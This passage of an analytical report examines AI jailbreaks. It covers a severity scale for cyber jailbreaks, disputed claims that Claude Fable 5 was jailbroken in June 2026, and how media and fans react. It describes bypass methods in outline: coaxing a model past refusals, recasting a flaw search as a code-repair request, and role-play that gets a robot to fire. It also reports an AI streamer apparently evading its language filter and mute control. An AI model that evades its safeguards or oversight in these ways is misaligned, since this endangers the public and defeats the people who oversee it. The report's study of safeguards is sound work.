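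The attacker would then have had a way into a vast number of computers that nobody knew to protect. Capability gain would be high, so scoring would continue. If the technique could find only this one flaw, it would score zero for breadth and might score low for ease or discoverability. But the evaluator could still raise the final level. Anthropic's reasons for doing so include finding a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even with a narrow or unreliable technique.

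Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell. The answer might be the same, word for word, but every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. The evaluator stops there and assigns level 0, even if the prompt is on social media and works on the first try.

The safeguard failed in the same way in both cases, so a CJS level doesn't measure how well a safeguard works. A developer whose classifier misses half of all forbidden requests could still receive only zeros if nothing that got through was new, while a single failure of an excellent classifier could be critical. The previous section's success rates measure how often a safeguard fails, and a low severity level isn't evidence that it fails rarely.

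### What the scale does with a typical show

CJS covers only cyber misuse, so it can't rate most of what performers elicit, such as the swearing that Fortnite players got from the game's AI-voiced Darth Vader in 2025, explicit role-play, or a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm. Of the four successes in Pliny's GPT-OSS post, it could rate only the malware. Evaluators would need the malware itself, since a screenshot of code doesn't show whether the code works or whether ordinary tools could have produced it.

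The heist scene is also outside the scale, but the same reasoning helps. If the old thief's method is in any locksmith's manual, the capability gain is zero. If it defeats the electronic lock of a current car and isn't public anywhere, the scene could do real damage despite its light tone. The host's question and the model's initial refusal are the same in both cases, so viewers would need a locksmith's expertise to tell them apart.

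For some subjects, a bypass can cause harm without giving the user any new capability, so capability gain is the wrong measure. When a chatbot discusses methods of suicide with a distressed teenager, the danger lies in how it responds to them and whether it steers them towards help, even though a search engine may offer the same information. Sexual content involving children is harmful and usually illegal whether or not similar material exists elsewhere. An explicit chatbot that imitates a real person, as Muse did with Vanniall, harms that person even if the user learns nothing new.

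StrongREJECT includes some of the missing subjects, such as sexual content and hate, but has no category for self-harm. It also rewards detailed, convincing answers, which is a poor way to assess a conversation with someone in distress. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score, from 0 to 10, which isn't limited to hacking. Forty per cent of the score depends on how many companies and models the jailbreak affects. The rest depends on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. The formula has no separate term for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak, so a trick that gets familiar information out of every major chatbot could score well and still be at level 0 on Anthropic's scale.

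When a performance does involve hacking, broadcasting it affects the score. Suppose a streamer finds a technique that gives attackers a real advantage. If finding it took months of specialist work and the streamer reports it privately, the technique scores zero for discoverability. If the streamer demonstrates it live with the prompt on screen, the technique gets full marks, because anyone watching can copy it. The scale is right to reflect this difference, because the public is in more danger in the second case even though the safeguard is no weaker. A clip that hides the prompt would fall in between, depending on how easily viewers could work it out.

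If performers start to quote their severity levels, this creates an awkward incentive to publish, because publishing a finding can make it look more impressive. The rule about zero capability gain limits the problem, since a trick that produces only tutorial material stays at the same level however many people see it.

The scale also needs the attempt budget, which performers rarely disclose, because ease of weaponization depends partly on how many tries an attack takes.

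### Who decides the score?

Anthropic proposed the scale and would use it on its own models, so it has an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software companies rating the flaws in their own products, and argues that an independent organization should maintain the scale. It suggests OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader rating system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, and so is not a neutral judge of who should maintain the scale, but Anthropic's conflict of interest is still real.

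Capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring, depends on a comparison that outsiders can repeat. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from other companies, could find the same software flaws. Anyone with access to those models and the details of the test can check this. If the weaker models can't find the flaws, the claim of zero capability gain does not hold.

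However, outsiders do need to know which code the models examined, what the prompts were, how much help people gave and what counted as finding a flaw. Willison (2026) relays security researcher Katie Moussouris's account of the disputed test, which she describes as a manual process with several steps. Someone who tried to repeat it from a one-line summary could easily get a different result. The other axes also leave more room for judgement, especially when a company decides whether to raise the final level.

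The government could grade jailbreaks instead. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from different companies. They would then assess how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, how many people can obtain the technique, and whether it works only for a single reply or through a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The developer would no longer make the decision, but the public would still depend on the agencies to publish enough for others to check.

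CJS leaves out information about the product, and changing the evaluator wouldn't supply it. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's computer systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It draws on experience with CVSS, the long-established scale for software flaws. Organizations often used CVSS to decide what to fix first, even though its scores didn't reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the organization's own systems were exposed. InsideAI's robot also shows why the product matters, because its "Sure!" is harmless unless the model controls a loaded gun.

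The comparison with other models can also understate the danger to the public, even when it is repeated. As ordinary models improve, the baseline rises, so a jailbreak that would have been critical one year may score zero the next. This is reasonable when a developer is deciding whether a particular jailbreak needs an urgent fix, since blocking it would achieve little if attackers could use five other models instead. But if all six models can help with the same serious attack, each developer can truthfully report that its own jailbreak adds nothing, even though the public is in more danger than before.

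## Was Claude Fable 5 jailbroken in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later because of a US government order. Around that time, there were three separate reports of people getting past its safeguards. One came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and another from Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots on X. The third was an unpublished report by Amazon researchers, which appears, from public information, to have led to the government's order.

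### What Anthropic had promised

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its classifiers and the fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in place. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Anyone who could disable Fable 5's classifiers would have roughly the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, so officials had a reason to care about jailbreaks of Fable 5.

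Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that outsiders in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws privately, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic defined this as any prompt, script or other tool that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. Davies compares a universal jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks* to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, rather than one toxic remark.

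Anthropic's claims were narrow enough that a single forbidden answer couldn't contradict them. According to SC Media, the bounty involved about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with hacking and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a success on more realistic ones. The company also said at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

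Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a launch-day X post by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. He wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent.

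Anthropic also published a more favorable result that day. An outside partner gave Fable 5 harmful hacking requests one at a time, and the model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The two results are consistent because Anthropic could study public techniques in advance, whereas UK AISI developed its own.

### Pliny's announcement and Anthropic's denial

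Soon after the release, Pliny posted that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he claimed that he had used several AI agents together and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He published several screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, which Anthropic doesn't treat as a secret.

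Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every large language model. Fable 5's strongest protections are the classifiers, which run separately from the model, so talking the model out of a refusal doesn't turn them off.

Anthropic had also examined the examples. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

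SecurityWeek doesn't report which model Anthropic thought had produced the other outputs. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is the obvious candidate. If it did produce them, the safeguard had worked, and Pliny's screenshots showed the weaker model's answers under the stronger model's name. But he was using several agents, and one of them could have run on a third model.

Anthropic lists cybersecurity and chemistry among the areas that the classifiers cover, but not psychological manipulation. Explosives may or may not count as chemistry. An answer about manipulation could therefore show that Pliny had overcome Fable 5's refusal training, but not that he had beaten a classifier.

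Anthropic's denial depends partly on a strict definition of a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In a footnote to its launch announcement, Anthropic had used the term more broadly, contrasting universal jailbreaks with "more minor jailbreaks" that work only in limited contexts. By that standard, Pliny may well have achieved a minor jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* fairly points out that the two sides may both be acting in good faith, because they are measuring different things.

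### What the Amazon researchers found

The best public description of the Amazon report is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had shown her the report privately and asked for her opinion. The researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, plus new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code. They turned the results into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked, which took several manual steps.

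The milder request got round the refusal because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in software. The researchers needed no role-play, cipher or long argument with the chatbot, and the exchange would have had little entertainment value.

SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help in cyberattacks. The accusation was odd coming from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic about them.

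On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped receiving responses at 9:59 p.m. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the US government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

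None of these accounts describes Pliny's post as a factor in the decision. But some early coverage did not clearly separate the cases. SiliconANGLE first linked the order to the UK AISI jailbreak, then gave the Journal's account of Amazon's jailbreak. It also presented Anthropic's claim that the flaw was minor as a response to the UK AISI finding, when Anthropic was referring to the request to repair code.

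### How serious was it?

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of a council of scientific and technical advisers to the president, gave the government's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his post. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he declined. Sacks argued that it is hard to dismiss a bypass as minor if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

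Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying such a standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The statement didn't say whether Amodei had refused to act.

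Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the Amazon researchers had bypassed any guardrail. She wrote that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that couldn't help with this would be worse at defence. She also thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed".

The three accounts disagree mainly about what the researchers obtained by bypassing the guardrails. Sacks treats the guardrails as containing a weapon, so he considers any bypass alarming. Anthropic and Moussouris judge the bypass by what the researchers got, which was help with ordinary flaws. On the available evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case about this technique. Kahn, who isn't a party to the dispute, observes that the technique as Moussouris describes it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, finding several flaws by itself and combining them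 into an attack.

Sacks's account is also partly second-hand. He introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside the government. Moussouris had read the report, and she knows the field well, having created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and by her own account she seemed to be the only outside expert who had seen the document. (The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, reported that she said Anthropic wasn't paying her.)

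Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their signatures add less to the technical case than their number suggests. The letter does show that many experts thought such tools too useful to restrict over this kind of finding. But its organizer, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken to the technical staff involved, and told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

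The finding looks a little worse than early defences of Anthropic suggested. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", pieces of code that show a flaw can be exploited. Moussouris wrote only of scripts that test repairs, and Anthropic's statement of 12 June didn't mention exploit code. But on 30 June Anthropic confirmed that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The descriptions may overlap, since the natural way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. Still, Moussouris describes people doing much of the work by hand, whereas Anthropic says the model itself wrote the demonstration.

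The government's severe response is poor evidence that the jailbreak itself was severe. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time in a separate dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection with earlier quarrels. However, Willison quotes an Axios source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the matter might come down to a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Since a change of attitude wouldn't fix a jailbreak, this suggests the administration had other concerns.

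### The new classifier

Anthropic then worked with the government to train a classifier that recognizes the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

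So Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but she was right about the drawback, because Anthropic said the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's safeguards were already known for being oversensitive. The open letter's signatories recalled security professionals joking about them on launch day.

That the controls were lifted doesn't mean Fable 5 had become impossible to jailbreak. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment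 included the old safeguards, the testers apparently didn't regard the Amazon finding as proof that those safeguards were weak. Anthropic also told users to expect many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

### Three meanings of "jailbroken"

In the loosest sense, a model has been jailbroken if someone gets it to give an answer that looks forbidden. Pliny probably did this with Fable 5. Anthropic accepted that some of the outputs came from the model and described his method as a way of keeping it responding despite its refusals. But people have jailbroken almost every chatbot by this standard, so meeting it does little to distinguish Fable 5 from the others.

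A stricter definition of a jailbreak requires defeating the classifiers. To meet it, Pliny would have to show that Fable 5 itself, rather than a fallback model, had answered a request the classifiers were supposed to stop. His public evidence doesn't show this. UK AISI says it got malicious answers and some malicious actions, and Anthropic mentioned the institute's progress when it described how it had tested the classifiers.

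The Amazon technique also meets this definition, though narrowly. Anthropic called it a bypass and said it had reached a behaviour that the classifiers block only as a precaution. Moussouris could point to the list that Anthropic published after the redeployment, which describes fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that the classifiers aren't meant to stop. But the same list includes developing exploits among the high-risk activities that Anthropic expects to block, and Anthropic had said at launch that the cybersecurity classifiers covered exploitation. The one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report therefore looks like a real miss, even if that exploit was harmless.

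Under the most demanding definition, a jailbreak must provide a real capability gain. The evidence suggests that the Amazon technique did not. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If the capability gain was zero, the technique belongs at the lowest level of Anthropic's severity scale. UK AISI's public remarks don't establish how much an attacker would have gained from its jailbreak. Only Anthropic has published an assessment of Pliny's outputs, and it said they contained nothing new.

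| Finding | A forbidden-looking answer | Defeat of the classifiers | Real capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny's screenshots | Probably, for some of them | Not shown | Not shown, and Anthropic denies it |
| UK AISI's jailbreak | Yes, by the institute's account | Yes, though only sometimes for tasks with several steps | Unknown |
| Amazon's technique | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Probably none |

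Fable 5 was therefore jailbroken in June 2026, in the sense that skilled testers got past its classifiers, but there is no public evidence that anyone obtained dangerous help that other models couldn't give. On 30 June, Anthropic came close to conceding that the model had been jailbroken when it wrote that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. This was a noticeable change from its earlier statement to SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must provide meaningful help with something dangerous.

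The British finding may be the most significant of the three, although it received much less attention. It involved malicious answers from the model and progress towards the universal jailbreak that Anthropic had said nobody had found. By contrast, the Amazon technique mainly got the model to do useful work on code, and Pliny's screenshots may partly show a different model.

### What outsiders could not check

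Pliny's claim depends on which model wrote each answer, and his screenshots don't prove that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. If Pliny used the programming interface, the usage records that Bricken and colleagues describe would have identified the model. Publishing those records with the full conversations could have settled part of the dispute.

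Outsiders can't check the denial either. Anthropic didn't publish an analysis that matched each screenshot to a model or to a public source for the same information. Its review of wider usage relied on customers' conversations, which it can't simply release. Anthropic also had to recognize dangerous content that its own classifiers might have missed, and SecurityWeek doesn't describe how. The company requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days and promises to delete it after that in almost all cases, so many of the relevant conversations may no longer exist.

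Repeating the tests would be the usual remedy, but the public could use the original version of Fable 5 for just over three days. When the model came back on 1 July, it had a different classifier, so a technique that failed in July might have worked in June.

Outsiders don't have the report behind the Amazon finding, so they don't know how many requests the researchers made, how often Fable 5 complied, or how much of the exploit demonstration was the model's own work. They therefore can't properly repeat Anthropic's comparison with eight other models, which is the strongest evidence that there was no capability gain. There is also some doubt about what the report contained. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it saw as previously known, while Moussouris wrote that the researchers had planted some of them in new code. The researchers would know about flaws they planted, but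 a model couldn't have read about them beforehand, so finding them is a somewhat better test of skill.

The government did not provide its own evidence either. Anthropic said the letter it received contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic is also the public's only source for the favourable verdict of the government's testers.

### Claims against later models

No similar sequence of public boast, detailed denial and government order is known to have followed the release of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. But DW reported in June that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

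For Fable 5.1, which came out in September, Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Critical is the top level of its scale, so there could still have been many less severe jailbreaks. The statement is consistent with Franco's study, in which an automated attacker got harmful answers from Fable 5.1 without the surrounding filters. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for this model too, though it said the classifiers made fewer mistakes on harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch.

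Anthropic later declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In June the institute had needed only hours to find a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic had disclosed the institute's progress on the day the model came out. Without early access, the institute couldn't give the public a similar warning when Mythos 5.1 launched.

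In November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, reported on four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok across two scenarios, as described in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). All four chatbots first refused, then gave the testers information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are far too few to estimate how often this happens. But the auditors assessed whether the answers would help an attacker, which launch-day screenshots seldom establish, and because the tests were covert, they had no audience to please while testing.

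iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published by a Greek technology site on 5 December, reported the most recent complaint. A security researcher said that ways of bypassing the protections of Anthropic's chatbots still worked months after he described them in July with collaborators from the SEI CERT, a long-established computer security group in the United States. He also said that the company did not answer emails pointing out its mistakes. This is one researcher's account, and it doesn't establish how dangerous the chatbots' answers were or whether they came from the newest models. If it is accurate, Anthropic treated his findings very differently from the Amazon report, which it had answered with a new classifier in less than three weeks, while a government order was keeping its best models off the market.

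## What do viewers and reporters conclude?

InsideAI gave a conclusion in the title of its robot video, "ChatGPT in a real robot does what experts warned", and some reporters adopted it. Al Bawaba's *Man asks Robot to shoot him!* (2025) continued its headline with "How AI could pose a threat to humans" and cited unnamed experts. The table compares this report with six others.

| Report | Who or what shoots, in the headline | Mention of a helper or staging | Viewers' reactions, as reported |
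|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley | ChatGPT | Some users suspect the editing | Doubt |
| Bizz Buzz | An AI robot | None | Disbelief and humour |
| NDTV | A robot | None | Shock and humour |
| Lam | An AI-powered humanoid robot | Only in a viewer's phrase, "staged demonstration" | Shock and concern |
| Al Bawaba | A robot, at a man's request | None | "Widespread concern" |
| PC Gamer | AI-powered robots, as a joke | A human helped to send commands | None quoted |
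| RoboHorizon | Nobody; the headline calls the jailbreak "hype" | Staged and remotely controlled | Panic, with nobody quoted |

Only Buckley's headline says ChatGPT itself shot someone. The headlines that attribute the shooting to a robot are hardly more cautious, because a person may have fired the gun. PC Gamer was the only outlet to mention the human helper, in half a sentence. Someone who read only NDTV, Bizz Buzz or Al Bawaba would have had little reason to ask who fired the gun.

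Details also changed as the story spread. In PC Gamer's transcript, Howell's threat to turn off all AI fails, and Max keeps refusing until asked to role-play. Lam, relaying a report from the website Interesting Engineering, presents the threat and the role-play as a single change of tactics, so readers might think the threat had helped. Al Bawaba leaves out ChatGPT and says Howell called the request a "simulation scenario". That wording would make the failure look less serious, since a model might reasonably agree to shoot someone in a simulation.

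Reporters draw conflicting lessons from the same shot. Buckley points readers to a petition to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. PC Gamer suggests that people should perhaps worry less about superintelligence and more about products already on sale. Lam ends with a French AI safety campaigner's warning that AI could copy itself across the internet like a virus, while RoboHorizon focuses instead on criminals controlling robots remotely. One shot from a BB gun is poor evidence for any of these views, which the writers probably held before they saw it.

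The viewers quoted in these reports were sometimes more careful than the reporters. Of the four NDTV quoted, one asked whether the AI knew that the gun fired pellets, and another noticed how quickly Max fired. A third thought the lesson was to learn how to prompt an AI, and the fourth joked about having Max play a self-destructive robot and jump off a cliff. None of them concluded, as NDTV did, that the video showed how easily people can bypass AI safety protocols. But these comments are not a representative sample of viewers, because reporters chose a handful from a video with more than a million views, and most people who watch a video never comment on it.

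### How a disputed claim became the cause of a shutdown

Some headlines soon reported Pliny's claim about Claude Fable 5 as fact. On 12 June, the Spanish news site Qué! published *Claude Fable 5 hackeado en menos de 48 horas* (2026), which said that someone had hacked the model in under 48 hours and that Anthropic's safest model "falls". SecurityWeek, writing about the same post on X, put Anthropic's denial in its headline.

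The security expert Bruce Schneier relayed the claim in two sentences on his blog. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) describes guardrails meant to stop the model from creating cyberattacks, but says the restriction "was bypassed within days". Schneier doesn't mention the denial, which SecurityWeek had published at least a week before readers began commenting on his post on 23 June. He also calls Fable 5 a safe version of the earlier Mythos Preview, when Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos 5.

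His main sentence is still defensible, because the UK's AI Security Institute did get past the classifiers within days. However, his readers took the post to be about Pliny, whose public evidence doesn't show that he got past them. One reader accused Anthropic of hubris for calling its model "safe and secure", although the company had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent jailbreaks completely. Another thought Pliny's success meant "not much", since hardly anyone else has his tools and experience. A third argued that it was too soon for safety laws because nobody yet knows what harms AI will do. Another asked which model had written a florid comment comparing Fable 5 to Prometheus, so some of the comments may not come from human viewers.

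After the government's order, some coverage linked the shutdown to Pliny's post, which probably didn't cause it. AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5* states that the government believed someone had found a jailbreak and describes Pliny's claim in the next sentence, so readers could easily connect the two. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, called Pliny's jailbreak the "proximate cause" of the shutdown. Two days earlier, Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) had cited the Wall Street Journal's report that the Amazon researchers' jailbreak triggered it.

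Hall was writing for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems and sells a tool for scanning them. The company benefits if customers believe one stranger's post can take a product off the market, but Hall mainly argued that the viral jailbreak mattered less than 0DIN's own count of working jailbreaks. 0DIN had run its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new Claude model, and 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

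In the same week that Qué! wrote about Fable 5's fall, 0DIN's count suggested that the model was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. The shutdown interrupted the testing, Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the number of tries, and Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 to resist known techniques. The count is still better evidence about progress than a headline, because it compares several models using the same collection of attacks.

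### When coverage becomes data

News reports can also end up in databases that researchers and officials use to count AI failures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into "incidents", in which AI has caused harm, and "hazards", in which it might. One entry, *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, covers research showing that people could easily jailbreak ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots.

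The monitor classifies this as an incident. Its explanation, labeled "AI generated", is that jailbreaking produced dangerous content and that this was "a realized harm, not just a potential one". The entry lists the general public as affected and includes psychological harm. But the news it summarizes is a warning from researchers about what might happen if people exploited the weakness. "Hazard" would be the better label unless someone used the material or was harmed by seeing it.

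This matters to anyone who counts entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous. A widely reported jailbreak video could enter a database in the same way, and a rise in the count might then partly reflect reporters' growing interest in jailbreaks. One entry isn't enough to establish how often this misclassification happens, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. A researcher can avoid the problem by reading the entries and counting only those in which someone outside the test came to harm.

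### Does watching a failure change people's minds?

Articles and comments don't show whether a video changed anyone's opinion. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to watch a successful jailbreak, a refusal or an unrelated clip, then asking how much they trust the product and whether they want stricter laws. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) noted that researchers had neglected even the more basic question of how the public's perception of AI risk relates to its trust in AI companies and regulators. It used a nationally representative US survey from 2023, which can show how attitudes relate to one another but not how a particular video affects them.

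Two other studies come closer, though neither used jailbreak videos. In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), a pilot study, people encountered AI systems that seemed to hold opinions. Those who found the interaction smooth wanted more regulation (average score 3.57) than those who found it erratic (2.88). The difference was about two-thirds of the typical spread in people's answers (Cohen's d = 0.65). People who were surprised that an AI could maintain an ideological position also wanted stricter laws than those who weren't, but this effect was smaller (d = 0.43).

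The study goes too far in concluding that AI alarms society when it works well, not when it fails. Participants judged for themselves whether the interaction was smooth, so people who already wanted more regulation may have been more inclined to see the AI as capable. The groups were also small. The effect size and significance test imply that the smaller one had at most a little over 20 people.

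Even if the result holds up, it is hard to apply to a jailbreak. The safeguard fails, but the chatbot may then give a fluent and capable answer, so viewers see both incompetence and competence. A viewer impressed by the answer might want more regulation for that reason, without thinking much about the safeguard.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and believing that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that there was something it felt like to be the model. It randomly assigned respondents to a control version of the question, a version describing a project with safeguards, or a version describing a project without them. Respondents then rated their support on a five-point scale.

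In the control version, 41.6 per cent of the public supported the project and 34 per cent opposed it. Calculations from the published statistics, which cover nearly 1,200 responses, suggest that the version people read accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in support, while whether they were AI researchers or members of the public accounted for only about 1 per cent. Information about safeguards can therefore considerably affect people's attitudes, at least towards an imaginary project. A convincing jailbreak video might have a similar effect if it changed what viewers believed about a product's safeguards, but a written statement that safeguards are missing is much clearer than a video of one chatbot being jailbroken.

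### When the audience plays along

Some audiences treat rule-breaking by an AI as part of the fun. Neuro-sama, an animated character run by a language model, has streamed games, songs and conversation since December 2022. In early 2023 the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned the channel for hateful conduct after Neuro-sama expressed scepticism about the Holocaust. By November 2025 the channel ranked eighth on Twitch's all-time subscription list and was the only one in the top 20 with a non-human streamer.

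In *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) studied comments on 331 clips from a fan-run YouTube channel. They kept comments of more than ten words, then sampled 2 to 20 from almost every clip, half from the more liked comments and half from the less liked. They sorted the resulting 1,891 comments into themes.

In 18.5 per cent of the comments, viewers discussed what Hu and Freeman call boundary-pushing, including apparent attempts by Neuro-sama to get round Vedal's language filter or mute control. When Neuro-sama garbled a message while muted, one viewer called this "one of the most human things" it had done. Another wondered whether it had misspelled a word on purpose so that a guest couldn't read the subtitles. Viewers responded to ordinary glitches in similar ways, calling a delay while the system processed donations "kind of cute" and taking a mistimed blush to mean that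 the character was secretly embarrassed.

In a typical entertainment jailbreak, the host attacks rules set by an absent company. Here the rule-maker is on screen, the character seems to defy him, and his struggle to regain control is part of the entertainment. Viewers take part too, because the character answers their chat messages. Hu and Freeman describe a feedback loop in which viewers help shape the character's behaviour and then reward it, even when it is harmful. One commenter thought the AI's sense of right and wrong amounted to "what would be funny to twitch chat".

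These fans may not all believe that Neuro-sama has intentions. Someone who writes that a blush shows embarrassment may be joining in the fiction. Other comments were quite technical. In about 7 per cent, viewers traced biased or toxic behaviour to the training data, and in about 14 per cent they discussed how hard it was to moderate the character or improve its ethics. One viewer said that Vedal had received death threats over something the AI did, which suggests that some people seriously blamed its creator.

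The percentages describe comments from devoted fans of one character, not the views of everyone who watches AI streams. Hu and Freeman also deliberately oversampled less popular videos. Their study is most useful as a warning against taking comments literally, including those under jailbreak videos.

### What a successful jailbreak supports

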